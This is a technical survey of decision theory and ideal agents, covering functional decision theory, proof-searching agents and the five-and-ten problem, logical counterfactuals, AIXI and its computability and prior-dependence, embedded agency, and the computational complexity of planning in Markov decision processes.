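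As with Eve's apple, the best plan and the best action at a given step can differ. The logically optimal output here is Right because it takes the evidence fully into account, but the logically optimal policy is to take Left.

### An agent that searches for proofs

The functional formula requires a graph of how each function's output affects everything else. Pearl worked out how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

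Soares and Fallenstein describe a method that avoids the graph. Write the whole environment as a program *E*, which contains the agent's program *A* and returns an outcome. Then search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst and start with the best.
2. For each policy in turn, look for a proof that if *A* returns that policy, then *E* returns that outcome.
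3. Return the first policy that has such a proof.
4. If no policy has one, move on to the next outcome.
5. If no policy has a proof for any outcome, return the first policy in alphabetical order.

Against a copy of itself, the program can get an outcome of 3, 2, 1 or 0. The search finds no proof that either action yields 3, because that would require the copies to act differently. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and the program returns "cooperate". No one has to specify where the copy is, because the proof establishes that. The method can't be run, though, because its search has no time limit. A program that could always tell when no proof exists could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein offer the method as a definition of the best policy.

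The method is flawed even as a definition. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and *A* is a program that always prints "Low". We can prove in arithmetic that *A* doesn't print "Medium". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so we can also prove that if *A* prints "Medium", the outcome is worth 3. The method may therefore rank Medium as the best policy, although High is better.

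This particular mistake can't happen when the method evaluates its own choice. If it returned a policy because of a proof that it wouldn't return that policy, a false statement would be provable in arithmetic. But the definition is then reliable only for agents that already use it. Soares and Fallenstein ask in what sense a program that always prints "Low" could have chosen High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

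Better prediction can also hurt this agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and the agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

### The five-and-ten problem

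A small change to the proof search can make an agent fail at a much easier task. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, then takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. This seems safe, since no such proof should exist.

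Löb's theorem shows that one does. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can prove *S* itself. Let *S* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose *S* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
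3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is an "if" statement with a false first part, and is also true.
4. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, *S* is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The result still holds when proofs are limited in length, as long as the limit is high enough. More thinking doesn't help the agent, because the proof contains no error. *S* is true, but only because the agent acts on it. Researchers call such a proof spurious.

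Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove certain statements. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so they do cooperate, even if they are not copies of each other.

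Several repairs for the five-and-ten problem target different steps of the argument. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one in which the agent, if it finds a proof that it will take one bill, immediately takes the other. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The rule also blocks step 1. To show that the agent takes the $5, the system would have to prove that the new rule never applies, which would mean proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't do that.

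The repair protects an agent that reasons about itself, but it doesn't help the agent judge what other fixed programs should have done, such as the one that always prints "Low". It also doesn't extend easily to uncertain environments, where the agent needs probabilities instead of proofs.

Changing the logic is another option. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and presents two that avoid this. Using either one removes the theorem behind the spurious proof. But as long as "if" statements with a false first part count as true, the agent still can't usefully evaluate an action it knows it won't take.

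An agent could also try each action at random from time to time and learn from the results. But the results can mislead it when an unexpected action has different effects from a habitual one. For example, a security guard who steals once on an unforeseeable whim may get away with it, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character won't hire a guard whose policy is to steal. The guard needs to know the effects of that policy, which random trials don't measure.

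*Decisions with non-logical counterfactuals*, a forum post, traces the five-and-ten problem to the word "I" in "what if I took this action?", which refers both to the real agent and to an imagined one. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objects to supposing that a function returns *b* when it really returns *a*. It suggests starting from a description that leaves out what the function returns, so that several outputs are consistent with it. Someone still has to decide what else to leave out, because facts about a copy or a predictor can reveal the missing output.

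### When an option's value depends on the program's choice

Some decisions seem to have no optimal output because they refer to the program making them. In what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a safe option that pays ½ and a risky option that pays 1 only if the agent's own program picks the safe one. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option runs into a contradiction, because whichever option it knows it will take, the other is worth more.

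The contradiction depends on how one evaluates the option not taken. If the program returns "safe", the risky option is worth 1 only if one changes the action while holding the program's output fixed. Under functional decision theory, one changes the output itself. Returning "risky" would then yield 0 and returning "safe" would yield ½, so "safe" is the logically optimal output under this reading, and the agent can choose it consistently. An agent that learns from repeated offers also comes to take the safe option.

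A causal theorist can't use this solution. Schwarz discusses decisions in which, whichever option the agent expects to take, some alternative looks better. He holds that the agent should then remain undecided, in a state where no option looks better than its indecision. In the Adversarial Offer, an agent that assigns probability *q* to its program choosing the safe option values the risky option at *q*, so it is indifferent when *q* is ½. But a logically omniscient agent can't be in that state, because it knows what its program will return.

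### Supposing something impossible

In functional theory, the agent avoids the contradiction by supposing that a function returns something it does not return, and Schwarz doubts that this makes sense. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction and stop. If one can derive anything from "this function returns *defect*", the supposition can't guide a choice. Schwarz also notes that an agent who supposes this would presumably still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. The agent's probabilities would then break the usual rules.

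It is also unclear whether imagining a different output in one decision should change the outputs assumed in others. Suppose the function returns *B* in one decision and *B′* in another. If the agent imagines that the function returns *A* in the first and no longer assumes *B′* in the second, it may choose an action in one decision because of the benefits of a different action in the other. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who chooses *A*, which is at least possible.

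Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of what it would mean for a fixed program to output something else, but they consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even when its falsity would be a contradiction. This comparison suits an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output and can treat several outputs as possible, but it helps much less with a logically omniscient agent, which already knows which output is correct. Demski reports that methods for assigning probabilities to unproved statements have so far produced something closer to evidential decision theory than to the counterfactuals that functional decision theory needs.

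Schwarz also disputes that functional agents do better. Suppose having children would make your life miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. Your father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A causal agent in the same position doesn't have children and has a better life. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that functional agents outperform causal and evidential ones when accurate predictors are present. Both results can be right because they concern different decisions.

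### Which function a machine computes

Functional decision theory recommends cooperating with a copy because both machines compute the same function. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about which function a physical machine computes. A foreign calculator might work like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever the ordinary one shows it. If the sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators compute different functions. If people in that country use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function in different notation. The machinery is the same in both cases. If which function a machine computes depends on how we read its symbols, then so does whether a predictor is running your decision function, and thus what you should do.

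Looser standards create the opposite problem, because they count a vast number of physical processes as computing the agent's function. On many accounts of computation, a process performs a computation if one can match its states to the computation's steps. Perhaps even part of the US economy would compute the agent's function by this standard, in which case an agent imagining a different output would also have to imagine a different economy.

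Many predictors also don't compute anything like the agent's function. MacAskill describes one who predicts choices in Newcomb's problem from whether a person is Scottish or English. Functional decision theory seems to treat this as a correlation and recommend taking both boxes, though the usual reasons for taking one box apply equally. MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates such a correlation from a true prediction, so a tiny change in how the predictor works could reverse the recommendation.

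Demski agreed that specifying logical counterfactuals is very hard, but argued that other theories face the same difficulty. Causal theory requires working out what would happen if a physical system behaved differently, which also means supposing something contradictory if the laws of physics and the starting conditions determine everything. Demski argued that we need a way to tell which function a system computes anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering, and that a good account would not imply that our computations occur in the economy. Demski found the sharp line less troubling, because a tiny change in the numbers can reverse the recommendation of any theory that maximises expected utility.

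The calculator objection is weakest for exact copies. Two identical machines with the same input go through the same physical steps, so they compute the same function under any interpretation we apply to both. The objection is much stronger for predictors that work differently from the agent. It also applies to the proof-searching method, because someone has to describe the world as a program before the search can start, and that description already determines what each part of the world computes.

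Demski also suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a model along similar lines, in which agents have beliefs about how their own behaviour might be related to that of other agents. When an agent considers an action it would never take, it infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one, where others might also act differently. Under this model, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

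The choice of decision theory doesn't always matter. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) considers people who submit strategies for a game in which players can see one another's strategies. Some of them are altruists who want to maximise everyone's total welfare. The analysis first has each altruist choose the best strategy given what the others submit, as a causal theorist would. It then treats the altruists as a single bloc whose choices are linked, as a functional theorist would. Both methods favour altruism that depends on the other player's strategy.

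## AIXI, a definition of the optimal action when the environment is unknown

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching agent needs its whole environment written out as a program before it can start, and nobody could do that for most decisions. AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, avoids this problem by considering every program that the environment might be. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter offers AIXI as a definition of what an artificial intelligence should do. He points out that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because nobody has defined the problem of driving exactly.

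In each cycle *k*, AIXI sends an action *a*ₖ to its environment, which returns a percept *x*ₖ consisting of an observation and a reward *r*ₖ. AIXI's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of *m* cycles. An agent that knew the environment could calculate the expected reward of every plan and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know the environment, so it does the same calculation using a prior, which assigns a starting probability to each computable environment.

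### A prior that favours short programs

The prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, therefore start with more weight, but every program keeps some weight until it conflicts with the evidence.

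This prior works very well for prediction. Suppose the shortest program that prints some infinite sequence is *K* bits long, and let *p*ₜ be the probability that the predictor gives to the symbol that actually comes next at step *t*. Hutter shows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,K\ln 2$$

For a 1,000-bit program, the total can't exceed 347 however long the sequence runs, so the errors shrink toward zero. If the predictor saw the digits of π from the start, it would soon be almost certain of each new one. No real machine can run this predictor, because it would have to add up the weights of infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything more.

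### The formula

At cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,x_1\ldots x_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is the series of percepts that program *q* returns in response to the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would return exactly the percepts *x*₁…*x*ₘ. AIXI learns because programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out of this sum. The bracket contains the reward still to come.

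The rest of the formula is a search through possible futures. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action in response. They alternate because the agent controls its actions but not its percepts.

The formula specifies most of what a logically optimal output depends on. The probabilities come from program lengths, the utilities are sums of rewards, and the rule is to maximise expected utility. Someone still has to choose the lifetime and the universal machine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with more general utility functions and shows that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Eve's preferences about the apple are not continuous, because no finite number of her choices determines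 whether she will take infinitely many pieces.

### A case with two environments

Suppose a machine has a green button and a red one, and only two programs could be running it. Both give a reward of 0.5 for each press of the green button. For each press of the red button, the 3-bit program Dud gives 0 and the 5-bit program Jackpot gives 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so Dud has a probability of 0.8 and Jackpot 0.2.

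With a lifetime of two cycles, the search runs as follows:

1. If the agent presses green first, it gets 0.5 and learns nothing. In the second cycle green is worth 0.5 and red is worth 0.2, so it presses green again. The total is 1.
2. If it presses red first and gets 0, the program must be Dud. It then presses green, for a total of 0.5.
3. If it presses red first and gets 1, the program must be Jackpot. It presses red again, for a total of 2.
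4. Pressing red first is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent presses green.

A longer lifetime leaves more time to use what the agent learns from pressing red.

| Lifetime in cycles | Value of green first | Value of red first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

With five cycles, the agent should try the red button even though doing so will probably earn no reward. AIXI has no separate rule for when to experiment, because the expected reward already includes the value of information.

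### How far AIXI is from being computable

The real formula has infinitely many programs in place of Dud and Jackpot. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine defines the prior. The argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Value ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means getting the full reward in every future cycle.

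1. Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions.
2. Another program can then run it as part of an environment. This environment pays 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and pays 1 forever after the agent does anything else. Since it is a program, AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight *w*.
3. In this environment AIXI earns nothing. It learns to predict this, so the value it expects falls towards 0 and eventually drops below *w*.
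4. Doing something else would be worth at least *w*, because this environment has predicted every percept correctly and still has at least its original weight.
5. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

A weaker standard is limit computability, which requires only a program whose estimates eventually settle on the right answer. A user can stop the program at any time and take its latest estimate. Leike and Hutter argue that any definition of a perfect agent should meet this standard, because an ordinary computer can't even approximate an agent that doesn't.

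Ties make exact optimality hard to reach even in this sense. With a lifetime of four cycles, both buttons are worth exactly 2. A person can see this from the arithmetic, but a program approximating AIXI has only estimates, such as 2.01 for green and 1.99 for red. If the true values differ, the better button's estimate eventually stays higher, but if they are equal, the order of the estimates may keep changing forever. No finite amount of computing can distinguish a tie from a tiny difference. Either button would be optimal, but a program that always switches to the one with the higher estimate may never settle. Leike and Hutter construct environments in which no limit-computable policy is exactly optimal under a fixed tie-break rule.

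This difficulty disappears if we accept an ε-optimal action, one whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. For example, a program can keep its current action until another action's estimated value is more than ε/2 higher. Because the estimates converge, the program can switch only finitely many times.

The ε-optimal version still isn't computable in general. For some universal machines, Leike and Hutter set up a choice between an action that gives a reward of ½ forever and one that gives a reward of 1 forever if a given program halts, but otherwise ends the environment. The values of the two actions differ by at least ⅛, so an agent that always came within 1/9 of the best value would have to pick the better one, and its choices would solve the halting problem, which no computable agent can do.

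For infinite lifetimes, the result also depends on how the definition treats programs that stop returning percepts, as if the world had ended. The original definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end, so an agent using it would turn down a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world and take a reward of 0.01 followed by zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received, which makes the ε-optimal version limit computable.

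| Environment | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known, computable and never-ending | Limit computable | Computable |
| Unknown, revised definition | Limit computable with the help of a halting oracle | Limit computable, but not computable for some universal machines |
| Unknown, original definition with infinite lifetime | Up to one level harder still | Not limit computable for some universal machines |

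A halting oracle is an imaginary device that says whether any given program halts.

When the environment is known, an agent can ignore the distant future if it accepts a small loss. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, all rewards after the first 528 cycles together add less than 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a finite search is enough to keep the loss within 0.01. This search is computable but impractical, because with two actions and two percepts per cycle, the search tree has about 10³¹⁸ branches.

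### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable version called AIXItl, where *t* limits computing time per cycle and *l* limits program length. It chooses among candidate programs, each of which outputs an action and an estimated value for that action.

1. Before the first cycle, go through every possible proof up to a chosen length. Keep each program that has a proof that it never claims more than the expected reward it would really get under AIXI's prior.
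2. Discard programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to *t* steps. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a claimed value of 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

The proofs prevent AIXItl from selecting a bad program just because it outputs a huge estimate of its own value. Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the length and time limits and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its value.

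Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. With *l* = 100 bits, which is less than 13 characters of text, and *t* = 1,000, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 quadrillion years per cycle. The initial search takes even longer, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs. For proofs of length *l*ₚ it takes on the order of *l*ₚ² × 2^(*l*ₚ) steps.

AIXItl can also miss good programs. Hutter notes that some programs might act well without giving a high estimate of their future reward, and others might never overestimate it but have no short proof of this. Switching programs between cycles can also cause problems, just as it is hard to take over someone else's chess game halfway through.

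### Whether AIXI is optimal

Hutter calls AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he also shows that no agent can do well in every environment. His example has two possible environments. In each, the first action leads either to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no agent can do well in both.

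Hutter therefore defends AIXI on other grounds. Its predictions converge to the truth in any computable environment, and it has the highest expected reward under the universal prior. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also suggests regarding AIXI as optimal by construction, just as statisticians call a procedure optimal once they have agreed on a reasonable prior. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same weighted average of rewards as a measure of intelligence, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound of that measure.

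*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) undermines most of these grounds. The choice of universal machine determines each program's length, and therefore its weight. This choice hardly matters in pure prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, but a bad choice can make an agent that acts fail completely.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" uses a "dogmatic" prior as its main example. For any computable policy, however bad, there is a universal machine that gives a lot of weight to an environment where the first departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. With this prior, AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it gets no evidence against this environment, because the environment produces the same percepts as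 the real one until AIXI departs from the policy.

In the button machine example, a threat with a probability of 0.2 is enough to stop the agent from ever pressing red. Suppose a third program has that probability, and it also gives a reward of 0.5 for green but gives nothing from the first press of red onward. The other 0.8 is divided between Dud and Jackpot as before. With *n* cycles left, pressing green throughout is worth 0.5*n*. Pressing red now is worth 0.8 × (0.6*n* − 0.4) = 0.48*n* − 0.32, which is less for every *n*. The agent therefore never presses red, no matter how many cycles it has, so the third program's probability stays at 0.2. If the machine is really running Jackpot, the agent misses out on half the reward.

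Leike and Hutter also show that Pareto optimality is trivial when the class includes all computable environments, because every policy is then Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. For any policy and any rival, there is a history after which the two act differently. Some computable environment produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in this environment, so it does not Pareto dominate the first policy.

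The intelligence measure has a similar problem, because it depends on the same choice of machine. AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum on a measure based on another machine. There is also a machine for which doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines look unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would justify excluding them as choices no sensible designer would make. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with little extra code. This doesn't settle which machine is the standard, and it may not exclude dogmatic priors. If the threat keeps the agent on the favoured policy until the expected reward falls to 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The amount of extra code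 the standard machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated the favoured policy is, and "always press green" is very simple.

AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, though not of actions it never tries. A Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead also approaches the best achievable value in a class of simpler environments where no mistake is permanent. An agent called BayesExp, which adds exploration, approaches the best value on average in every computable environment, whatever the universal machine. To do so, it has to take actions that it expects to sharply reduce its reward or to be dangerous. An agent can also approach the best value by falling into a trap that no policy can escape, because everything it does from then on is optimal.

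Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that an agent called AIQI eventually becomes ε-optimal if its prior gives some weight to the truth. Unlike all earlier universal agents with such guarantees, AIQI does not rely on a model of the environment. The objection about traps still applies, because the guarantee concerns only what the agent can still achieve after its past actions.

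Hutter's idea of optimality by construction still holds in a weaker sense, because AIXI's action is logically optimal relative to its prior. Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict this, but they show that the prior isn't neutral. Two agents that follow the formula with different priors can act in completely different ways on the same evidence.

### Worlds that contain AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that an ordinary computer could run, with coin tosses to represent chance. No such program can reproduce AIXI's own choices. The hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it, and the guarantee that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply in such a world.

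*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. The formula assumes nothing in the environment can alter the agent's policy, but a real robot can break or run out of power. Hutter noted in 2003 that a robot might work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, with no time to learn from the mistake. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive.

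Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses doesn't work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why, using two players who each have a list of strategies the other might follow. If the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's list, one can add it. But this changes the second player's predictions and therefore its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that strategy in turn changes the first player's best strategy. A solution needs a list that already contains the best strategies of players who use that list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

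A device called a reflective oracle makes such a list possible. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where the program may itself query the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite, which would contradict the oracle's answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly *p*. If such a program queries whether its probability of outputting 1 is above ½, the oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answers are consistent.

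In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Players who know the rules of a repeated game and hold such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. The result extends to games with unknown rules if each player regularly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the probability they assign it, and acts as if it were true.

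These strategies are limit computable, and so is a version of AIXI based on the same oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. They think its main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also study a more direct change, called Joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict both its percepts and its own actions. They show that its predictions can fail to become reliably correct in a very simple environment, where the reward is always 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. The action sequences that cause this failure are uncomputable, and it is unknown whether Joint AIXI would ever produce one. A standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1 lets Joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment.

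The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions, and each of their hypotheses is a whole universe with the agent inside it. They judge an action by what it would be evidence for, as in evidential decision theory. That theory can't evaluate an action with a probability of 0, so the agents' hypotheses include a universe in which they act at random, which gives every action a positive probability. This makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be unreasonable, as with the agent that takes $1 instead of $100.

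*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces the reflective universal inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle that lets these agents predict one another. The inductor is a predictor that averages over programs that can consult the inductor itself. If a program never produces an output, the inductor leaves out the missing probability, as Solomonoff's method does, while a reflective oracle may assign it to either answer. But all agents that use the inductor must share the same prior. They can also consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, even with unlimited computing power.

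## How hard the best action is to compute when the problem is fully specified

AIXI is incomputable largely because it has to consider every computable environment. An agent with a complete and correct description of its environment doesn't have that problem, but it may still be unable to work out its best action in time, or at all. The difficulty depends mainly on the form of the description, whether the agent can see the state of the world, how far ahead it has to plan, and whether other agents are making choices too.

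The standard description of a fully specified problem is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for taking each action in each state. The current state contains everything that helps predict the next one, so an agent that can see the state can ignore how it got there.

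### Visible states

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use a sandcastle as a small example. At each step, an agent on a beach can dig a moat or try to build a castle. Digging succeeds with probability ½. Building succeeds with probability ½ if there is a moat and ¼ if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. Suppose the agent wants a castle before its time runs out. It can find the best policy by working backwards:

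1. With one step left, it should build. This succeeds with probability ½ if there is a moat and ¼ otherwise.
2. With two steps left and no moat, digging first gives ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 0.375. Building first gives ¼ + ¾ × ¼ = 0.4375, so it should build.
3. With three steps left, it repeats the comparison using the values for two steps, and so on.

| Steps left, no moat | Dig first | Build first |
|---|---|---|
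| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.5781 |
| 4 | 0.6797 | 0.6836 |

Each extra step divides the gap by four but never closes it, so the moat is never worth digging.

This method, called backward induction, is fast when the description lists every state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. The robot can be in five locations, the laboratory has five levels of tidiness, and there are four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee. That makes 400 states. With seven actions, planning 100 steps ahead takes about 100 × 7 × 400² = 112 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. Planning of this kind is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. Computer scientists generally think such problems can't be solved much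 faster by splitting the work among many processors.

It is easier to describe the robot by listing its six features and how each action affects them than by listing all 400 states. Each additional yes-or-no feature adds a few lines to the description but doubles the number of states, so 30 more would give the robot about 430 billion states. Measured against the length of this compact description, planning is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can be fast in every case, even if P equals NP. If the plan has to finish within a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

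### Hidden states

The office robot can't tell whether there is mail unless it goes to the mail room. In a partially observable Markov decision process, several states may produce the same observation, so the agent's earlier observations can help it work out which state it is in. The best policy may therefore depend on the whole history, and such a policy is often far too long to write down.

A computer can still calculate the value of the best policy without storing the whole policy. It searches the tree of histories one branch at a time and keeps only the current branch in memory. This takes a modest amount of memory but an enormous amount of time, which is typical of problems in PSPACE. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning with hidden states over a finite horizon is among the hardest problems in that class.

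When there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem can be undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can always tell whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. A program that tests longer and longer plans will eventually find one above the threshold if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

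A problem may also have no optimal plan. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that works like a machine with a hidden warm-up. Each minute the agent waits, the machine has a ½ chance of becoming ready, but the agent can't see whether it has. Pressing start succeeds if the machine is ready and otherwise breaks it. Waiting *n* minutes before pressing start succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Waiting another minute always raises this probability, so no plan is optimal, but waiting ten minutes is ε-optimal for ε = 0.001.

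The table gives the main results. The middle column concerns the question of whether any policy is worth more than a given amount.

| Problem | Exact answer | Guaranteed near-best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible states, all listed | P-complete | Polynomial time |
| Visible states, compact description | EXP-complete | EXP-hard |
| Hidden states, no observations, finite horizon | NP-complete | No fast method unless P = NP |
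| Hidden states, policy uses only the latest observation, finite horizon | NP-complete | No fast method unless P = NP |
| Hidden states, policy uses the full history, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | No fast method unless P = PSPACE |
| Hidden states, infinite horizon | Undecidable | Undecidable for success probabilities, computable if later rewards count for less |

The last row has two entries because a finite search can find a near-best policy if later rewards count for less, as in the AIXI results for known environments, but even then no program can always tell whether the best value exceeds an exact threshold.

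Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. If they were equal, P would also equal NP, so P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

### A hidden clause

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how a planning problem can contain a satisfiability problem, which is like the guest-list problem. The task is to decide whether some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause in a formula true. Take the clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (x or not y), and turn them into a decision:

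1. The environment picks one of the clauses at random and doesn't reveal which.
2. The agent sets x to true or false, and then does the same for y.
3. The agent earns 1 if the hidden clause is true, and 0 otherwise.

Setting both variables to true makes all three clauses true, so it is worth 1. Any other setting makes one clause false and is worth 2/3. If we add the clause (not x or not y), every setting makes exactly one of the four clauses false.

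| Setting | False clause | Value with three clauses | Value with four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | (not x or not y) | 1 | 3/4 |
| x true, y false | (not x or y) | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| x false, y true | (x or not y) | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| x false, y false | (x or y) | 2/3 | 3/4 |

For a formula with *m* clauses, the best policy is worth 1 if some assignment of its variables makes every clause true, and at most 1 − 1/*m* otherwise. Turning the formula into a decision problem and calculating a given policy's value are both quick. A fast way to find the best policy would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and P would equal NP. The problem is hard only because the clause is hidden from the agent, which could otherwise easily make that one clause true.

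It is easy to do fairly well in this game. If each clause has three different variables, random settings make a clause false with probability 1/8, because all three variables must be set wrong. So random settings earn, on average, at least 7/8 of the best possible value.

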